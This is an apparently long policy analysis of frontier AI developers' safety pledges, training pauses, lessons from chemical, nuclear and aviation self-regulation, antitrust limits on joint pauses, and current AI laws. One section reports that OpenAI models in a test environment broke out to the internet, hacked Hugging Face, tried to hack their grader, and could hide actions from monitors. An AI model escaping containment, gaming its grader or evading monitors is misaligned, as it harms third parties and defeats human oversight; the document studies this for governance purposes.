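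Anthropic kept its promise at ASL-3, where it says it put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost and without anyone else's cooperation. It loosened the promise at the levels where keeping it might have meant falling behind competitors, before any model had reached those levels. Karnofsky explains why a company should be free to correct a bad rule, but the same freedom lets it remove a good rule that has become hard to keep.

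### The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's two pauses

Developers did hold back models in 2026, sometimes at short notice. The longest delay was Anthropic's, which held back its new model Mythos from February until June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay scathing about the company, quotes Amodei's later estimate that the wait probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June Anthropic also promised to slow down if every rival did the same. The essay dismisses this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

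In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks were deliberately unsolvable. According to *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a report in the Russian magazine Profile, the models found weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems and used them to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because its servers might hold the answers, and reached a limited amount of data and several accounts. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them, and Amodei writes that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

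In August OpenAI said it had paused the training of its powerful models for two weeks. It cut its research environments off from the internet more thoroughly and began to monitor its strongest models more closely. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing work of the models it covers. After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold but went on training smaller models to test the new defences.

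The defences failed again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped running them internally. It then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a more difficult route. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the pause made other companies safer too.

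OpenAI alone decided that the repairs were good enough. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

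No rival clearly gained from these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, but it must have trained that model earlier. A pause of 11 days or two weeks is also short compared with the months a large training run takes. The pauses show that a leading developer can halt its most important work within days. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a real loss for the sake of safety, because a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has reason to stop even if it cares only about avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers.

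### Amodei's three steps and the White House accord

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* between OpenAI's two pauses. It proposes three steps. First, each developer would take in embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents, as banking supervisors already do inside some banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, which could include a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Amodei compared this limit to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles and thought it was barely possible.

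Anthropic's September plan bound the company only to its first step, letting others watch. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls this a serious measure that no other laboratory had taken, but objects that letting others watch is different from slowing down, and that the plan left slowing down to steps that depend on other people. The objection is correct, and it makes the plan a weaker promise than its title suggests. Still, no agreement to slow down can last if the parties can't check on each other, and one company can begin allowing such checks on its own.

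OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and said his company would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the essay, but his version of restraint was narrower. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not prevent accidents during training and testing, where the Hugging Face attack began. Governments were less receptive. President Trump refused a slowdown, and China's *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

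On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
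3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism "and police yourselves". None of its four layers requires a company to slow down or hold back a model. The text does allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

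The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one important way, by bringing in an outside auditor. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the kind of company that signs them, and publicly verifiable. The accord is imprecise. It requires "robust" controls, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor or single testing method and will work out standards among themselves. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, so the public may know no more about compliance than it did in 2023.

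Anthropic and OpenAI both at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. The terms Anthropic announced for embedded evaluators on 15 October were more generous. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical part of a risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

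Anthropic carried out most of its September promise within five weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the original commitment excellent but says the labs have not provided full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. Developers also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that criticises one company too sharply may get no invitations from the others.

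### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. The company had also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company would extend the delay of at least six weeks if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

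Anthropic used the pause to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and began to train sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, but it did not announce a matching delay.

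Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing the products that earn it money, with new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The essay makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next one. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work. These objections don't show that the delay is a sham. METR's staff now work inside the company and could in principle confirm both the delay and the wait, which no outsider could have done a year earlier.

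### When restraint came, and what it cost

OpenAI twice stopped training, both times only after its agents had got out. Anthropic acted earlier. It added the ASL-3 safeguards before anyone is known to have misused Claude Opus 4 to make a weapon, and it was holding back Mythos months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its November delay is harder to classify. By Amodei's account, no incident prompted it, but the Hugging Face attack had helped persuade him to slow down, and he concedes that similar, less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic. The attack was a warning that did little harm, and responding to it is better than waiting for a catastrophe, but a first accident with a more capable model might do serious harm.

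It is hard to establish how much companies have lost through restraint, because most of the figures come from companies that want credit for those losses. Amodei calls the autumn setbacks "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. His estimate for Mythos is the clearest claim of a lost lead, but nobody has checked it independently. OpenAI's extra monitoring may eventually cost it more than either of its pauses, because it must pay for the additional computing as long as the monitoring continues.

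Investors did not treat Anthropic's delay as a loss. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although some funds had to buy the stock because an index provider was adding it to its global indexes at that day's close. If investors do reward caution, companies will need little enforcement to keep promises of this size. But six weeks is a small sacrifice for a leading company. The developers have not yet faced the choice described in the Seoul promise, in which a company finds its best model too dangerous and has to give it up while a rival carries on.

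The most reliable evidence that Anthropic delayed its training is the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights against theft, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The Tech Trenches essay doubts almost everything else in the November announcement but accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

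## What does the law add to self-regulation?

Besides punishing false statements in a prospectus about a company's promise, the law can require the company to make the promise, set a minimum for what it contains, check that the company keeps it, and penalize a breach. The criminologist John Braithwaite combined these four powers in a single scheme more than forty years ago, and several industries have since tried parts of it.

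### Braithwaite's scheme

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) starts from the problem that governments can't afford enough inspectors. Industries can inspect themselves more often. In 1968 an association of American securities dealers inspected 45% of its members, while government inspectors reached only 5.5% of non-member dealers the following year. Companies can also inspect more thoroughly. At one drug factory in Australia, the American parent company made two surprise inspections a year, usually with three inspectors who stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

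Company inspectors can also set traps that the law forbids government inspectors to set. One quality manager suspected that if his laboratory staff measured a drug at 80% strength, they would assume they had made a mistake and write down 100%. So he slipped weak samples into the tests to see who reported them.

But a company that is able to police itself may not be willing to. Braithwaite thought that voluntary programmes would stop violations that cost a company money, and some that cost it nothing, but that managers would commonly ignore advice that was expensive to follow. His remedy has five steps:

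1. The government compels each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances.
2. A regulator hears comments from the public, then approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The legislature sets minimum standards that all such rules must meet.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group to enforce the rules. Government inspectors mainly check whether this group is independent and tough, for instance by counting how many violators the company has disciplined.
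4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator. A director who fails to do so commits a crime.
5. The state can punish a company for breaking its own approved rules.

The fourth step would matter most for AI, where developers now judge their own models. If managers released a model against the advice of their safety staff, the head of that staff would have to report it. The regulator would then know which company to investigate without testing every model itself.

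The rules can differ from company to company. Braithwaite cites work by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that tightening a uniform standard can eventually make overall results worse, because more firms decide it is cheaper to risk the penalty than to comply. A regulator that approves rules company by company can ask more of those that can comply cheaply. But this is slower, especially if the public takes part. In 1973 American regulators took an average of six months to approve construction of a nuclear plant when only the applicant was involved. When an outside party had full rights to intervene, they took an average of 29 months, in which time AI developers release several generations of models.

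### Penalties that rise by steps

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which includes a revised version of the 1982 article, Ayres and Braithwaite say a regulator should respond to a breach by working up a pyramid of options. Persuasion is at the wide base, and the regulator tries it first and uses it most. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence.

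Intermediate penalties make the threat of closing a company believable. If closure is the only penalty, a regulator will hardly ever use it for a minor breach, and the company knows this. Persuasion alone doesn't work on a company that gains by ignoring it. With a full range of penalties, the regulator can treat an honest mistake gently and keep increasing the penalties for a repeat offender until it no longer gains by cheating.

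This approach works best when breaches are frequent and individually small, since the regulator learns about a company from how it responds to each one. It suits late reports and sloppy record-keeping at an AI company. But for a breach that could cause a catastrophe the first time, the regulator would need to be able to stop a training run or a release at once, without working through the lower steps.

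### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no threat of penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much to reduce. Members graded their own progress each year. The association had never expelled one for falling short, and a member of its board said the approach lacked force.

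King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They gathered the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and line of business. Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved no faster than non-members.

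In some analyses, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms and plants, although this stricter test depends heavily on the few firms that joined or left partway through. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care brought no large improvement in members' emissions, but weak evidence that it did harm.

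The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than they had before, while members kept to their old pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme turned public attention towards the companies outside it. They also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes good and bad companies look alike. AI safety frameworks could have the same effect. Once every frontier developer has one, customers can't identify the careful developers by whether they have a framework.

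The chemical industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative answered the criticism by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that the industry had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

### Inspection by rivals, with a regulator behind them

The nuclear industry's scheme has a much better reputation. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the utilities that owned America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Executives also have to answer to each other for the results. One of them told Claims Journal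 (2010) that "when the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees considers the nuclear power industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island a surprising success. He credits both peer pressure and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant and which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body, has twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The chemical industry's association also had peer pressure, but it had no comparable regulator to turn to.

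INPO had other advantages, so the comparison doesn't show how much the regulator mattered. It had few members, and government regulation limited the competition between them. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, credits insurance. Under a federal law, the owners of nuclear plants in effect insure each other against a large accident, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. The NRC was also far from a perfect supervisor. The advocacy group POGO complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that 76 high-priority safety improvements remained unfinished across at least 62 plants, including some that the NRC had counted as "resolved" as early as 1978. If both critics are right, INPO worked because a regulator or an insurer could make its members lose a great deal, not because the government watched every plant closely.

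Membership is still voluntary, and newcomers are harder to recruit. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join.

### Who keeps a promise to police itself

Comparing two industries leaves many possible explanations for the difference between them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, instead studied many American industrial plants under a single law, the Clean Air Act, between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through on a promise to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

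Regular inspection therefore seems to help, while promises that companies make under direct threat may be mostly for show. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's wish to behave well but can't replace ordinary enforcement. An AI regulator that relied on self-regulation would get better results from developers that were already careful than from those it had most reason to worry about.

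### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation shows how a scheme with a powerful regulator can still fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about this software.

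The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, about as strong a threat as a regulator can make, and it had people inside the company checking on its behalf. Neither helped, because the agency did not fully understand the system it was approving. Braithwaite's scheme partly guards against this by having government inspectors test the independence of the company's checkers and by making the chief checker criminally liable for silence, but the regulator still needs someone who knows enough to ask the right questions.

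### How much of this carries over to AI

The more successful schemes combined a serious threat with inspection by outsiders, and the Boeing case shows that they also need a regulator able to judge what it sees. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's list of what effective programmes have includes outside coercion, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

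The threat of losing a licence is weakest in AI. A nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, but an American company doesn't need one to train a frontier model, so a regulator has nothing to revoke unless a legislature creates a licence. RAND describes several other ways to enforce security standards on AI developers, including government-enforced standards for those building high-risk models and a programme that authorizes developers to supply the federal government. Under the second, the penalty would be losing a large customer. Such a programme would be easier to set up than a licence, but it wouldn't constrain a company that doesn't want government work.

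Outside inspection is more promising. There are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear utilities, and METR's staff already work inside Anthropic. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas INPO inspects all its members. Competition is also a greater obstacle in AI. Utilities rarely competed for customers, so they had little to lose by sharing what they learned about safety. An AI developer's discoveries about training may be its most valuable secrets, so inspectors who move between rival companies would need strict rules on what they could pass on.

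The regulator's lack of knowledge is a reason both for and against Braithwaite's scheme. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission reasoned that no government body could match the industry's expertise, so self-policing should supplement strong regulation. A government would likewise struggle to hire enough people who can test a frontier AI model, but it could more easily hire enough to check on a company's safety team. These inspectors might use the drug manager's trick and give the team a model secretly trained to have a dangerous capability, to see whether the team's tests detect it.

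Approving the company's rules in the first place is harder. A laboratory can measure the strength of a drug, but Anthropic's tests could not show clearly whether its models had crossed the company's own biological threshold. A regulator can't solve that problem by asking to see the results, but it can insist that the rules say what happens when a test is inconclusive, and require the stricter safeguards unless the company shows that they are unnecessary. Without such a rule, the company will decide the doubtful cases, which are the ones that matter. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* made a similar objection to British "safety cases", in which an oil company argues in writing that its operation is safe, because they leave the difficult part to the companies instead of the regulators.

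### When a broken promise is a deceptive practice

American law already offers a way to enforce some voluntary commitments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a company tells the public that it does something and then doesn't do it, the FTC can treat the statement as deception. The FTC doesn't need a special rule about AI to do this, because it is holding the company to its own statement.

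An FTC order turns a company's loose public promise into a duty backed by fines. After the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users about privacy, the company accepted an order in 2012 that bound its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order. This route is slow, since the large penalty came only after the second set of charges.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, thinks the White House accord could become enforceable in this way because the companies made their commitments publicly. It welcomes the accord's flexibility but worries that nobody has said whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or what the sanctions would be. Cato fears that an administration could use this vagueness to punish companies it dislikes. The accord also couldn't be enforced in this way against a new developer that never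 signed it, because that developer would have made no promise.

A deeper limitation of deception law is that it punishes companies for misrepresenting what they do, however dangerous or safe their conduct is. A developer that openly weakens its safety framework and then follows the weaker version has deceived nobody. The FTC would also find it hard to act on a target that the company had called "nonbinding", as Anthropic does in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Precise promises are the easiest to enforce, so a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague ones, or none. Enforced self-regulation addresses this by requiring the company to make a promise and letting a regulator reject one with too little substance.

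### When the law forbids a joint pause

Competition law can prevent the kind of restraint that developers say they want. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause of the kind Anthropic raised in June 2026 might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. One of these is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause might count as one because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

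The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but nothing commits them to the pause. The risk is greatest if they sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

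Game theory suggests that a pause is more likely to last if companies commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating. But each of these steps also helps an antitrust prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Arguing that a pause is for safety might not shield companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. But companies that relied on this argument would risk years of litigation and triple damages. Even a friendly federal administration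 couldn't fully protect them, since state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

The law firm Holland & Knight says that existing antitrust exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection. It says a court would view an agreement to invest together in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, much more favorably than an agreement to slow down. That is sound legal advice, but an agreement that lets every company keep its own timetable doesn't solve the problem of the race. Amodei has therefore asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

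Mondaq reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and that he warned of "moat digging", or building barriers against smaller rivals. His suspicion is reasonable. The companies that would use an antitrust waiver are the market leaders, and if they agreed to delay their next models, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were protecting the public or their profits. But this is a stronger argument against a broad waiver than a narrow one. Congress could exempt only pauses that begin after a model fails an outside evaluator's test, give each pause an end date, and let officials attend the companies' discussions. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants conditions to stop companies from using safety as cover for collusion.

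The Justice Department and the FTC are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could use it to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold, which he considers the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, so such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem. It would also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement.

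## Which AI laws can stop a dangerous model today?

The United States has no federal law that requires a developer to stop when a model becomes too dangerous. Several states have passed laws on frontier models, but these mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, order a model off the European market. The Act gives the Commission much less power over a model that a company has trained but not released.

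### The laws compared

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Training and internal use | Who can halt a model | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Makers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Development risks count, but only for models on the EU market | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
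| **California SB 53** | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | Confidential reports on the risks of internal use | Nobody | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Frontier developers, with most duties only above the same revenue | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Statement due before development | None in the law firms' accounts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

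The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does. The Commission can examine such a model and ask its maker to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses. But a company could withdraw a model from Europe and go on running it in California. The duties also apply to models that companies put on the EU market, so they largely don't cover a model that never leaves an American laboratory. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so the Commission could not have recalled it.

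New York's law requires a large developer to file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before developing or running a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This is a little like a licence, but the statement only lists who the company is, how to reach it and who owns it, so the requirement doesn't screen out dangerous models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department has broad power to write further rules, so it may ask for more later.

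Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which introduces annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, but on 9 September 2026 the state's governor signed two bills about auditors. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to start designating "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI risks, and to set its criteria by 2028. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer that does can present the audit in court if it is sued for harm, but the audit won't decide the case. The second bill, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Neither bill can stop a model, but they prepare a supply of auditors for a later law that might.

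### California's enforceable promise

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a partial version of the enforced self-regulation that Braithwaite proposed. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. If a company promises in its framework to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold, then releases one anyway, the state's Attorney General can sue. The state only has to show that the company broke its own rule, whereas the FTC's deception rules require the government to show that a company misled people.

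California's SB 53 lets AI companies write their own rules without a regulator's approval. The law lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover, including how the company sets its danger thresholds and protects unreleased weights, but the company decides what to promise about each. It can also weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have made its February 2026 retreat under this law just by explaining it publicly, which it did.

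SB 53's reporting duty also has a gap. The law counts the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or is injured. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this among several late changes that narrowed the bill. The attack on Hugging Face, the accident that did most to persuade Amodei to slow down, caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it fell under a different clause. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack meets that definition, so California may not have required anybody to report it.

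SB 53 does help the state learn about dangers inside a company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The public can't see these summaries. Employees who manage these risks can also report a serious danger to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them. If it does, a court can quickly issue an order protecting the employee. The law doesn't give courts a similar power to stop the model that worried the employee.

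### What the fines amount to

For a leading developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion a year, a fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be about ten and a half minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million for a repeat offence would be about half an hour.

As the earlier two-laboratory calculation showed, a fine deters only if the chance of detection times the fine is more than the company gains by cheating. This developer takes in about $137 million a day. If breaking its framework let it release a model one day sooner, and the model brought in 1% of that day's revenue, it would gain about $1.4 million. A single California fine wouldn't deter it even if the state caught every violation. The expected EU fine would exceed even a $100 million gain if the chance of detection were above about 7%.

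The Attorney General might count one episode as several violations, and a lawsuit would also bring the company legal fees and embarrassment. But penalties for even ten violations would total less than two hours of the company's revenue, so the California law probably deters companies mainly through publicity.

Legislators in both states began with larger fines. SB 53 once had a maximum of $10 million. New York cut its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied fines to the cost of a model's computing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the maximum at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% after that. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the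 maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. Fines set this way have the advantage of growing with the models, while a fixed maximum matters less each year to a company whose revenue is rising quickly.

SB 53's penalty clause also applies only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no fine for breaking these rules.

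### Enforcement up to December 2026

Neither Tam's late-November survey of American law nor the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) mentions a fine or a halted model under any of these laws. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since neither was meant to list enforcement actions. The laws are also new. By then, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, the Commission had been able to fine makers of general-purpose models for four, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

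Outsiders also have little official information about whether SB 53 is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first yearly summary of them, which will omit company names, is not due until 2027.

### How Congress might halt a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei explains why he now wants more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. He had seen this in Anthropic's own policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance work. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. A qualified outsider would test each model above a compute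 threshold, and the government could block or reverse its release. The tester could be a public agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects.

Several bills would create a power to stop a dangerous model, and they differ mainly in who must act and how serious the situation must be first.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require safety frameworks from large developers, as California does, with minimum standards that the government sets. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how an emergency order would work:

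1. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
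4. The company can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

An order could stop a model's training and internal use as well as its release, which no American law now in force allows. Defying one would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. That is about 7% of daily revenue for the company with $50 billion in annual revenue, so a company whose newest model earned more than the fine could afford to pay it. But deliberate defiance would also be a crime, and executives are likely to fear prison more than the fine.

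Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government acts first and the company can challenge it, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before halting anything. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This list omits a fourth danger that Amodei's essay had named for the government to act on, automated research that makes the other three worse.

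Going to a judge first makes it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes, which is a real danger when one order could cost a developer billions. But the model could keep running until the judge ruled. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional order seems a better way to handle that delay, since a wrong order would lapse after 45 days.

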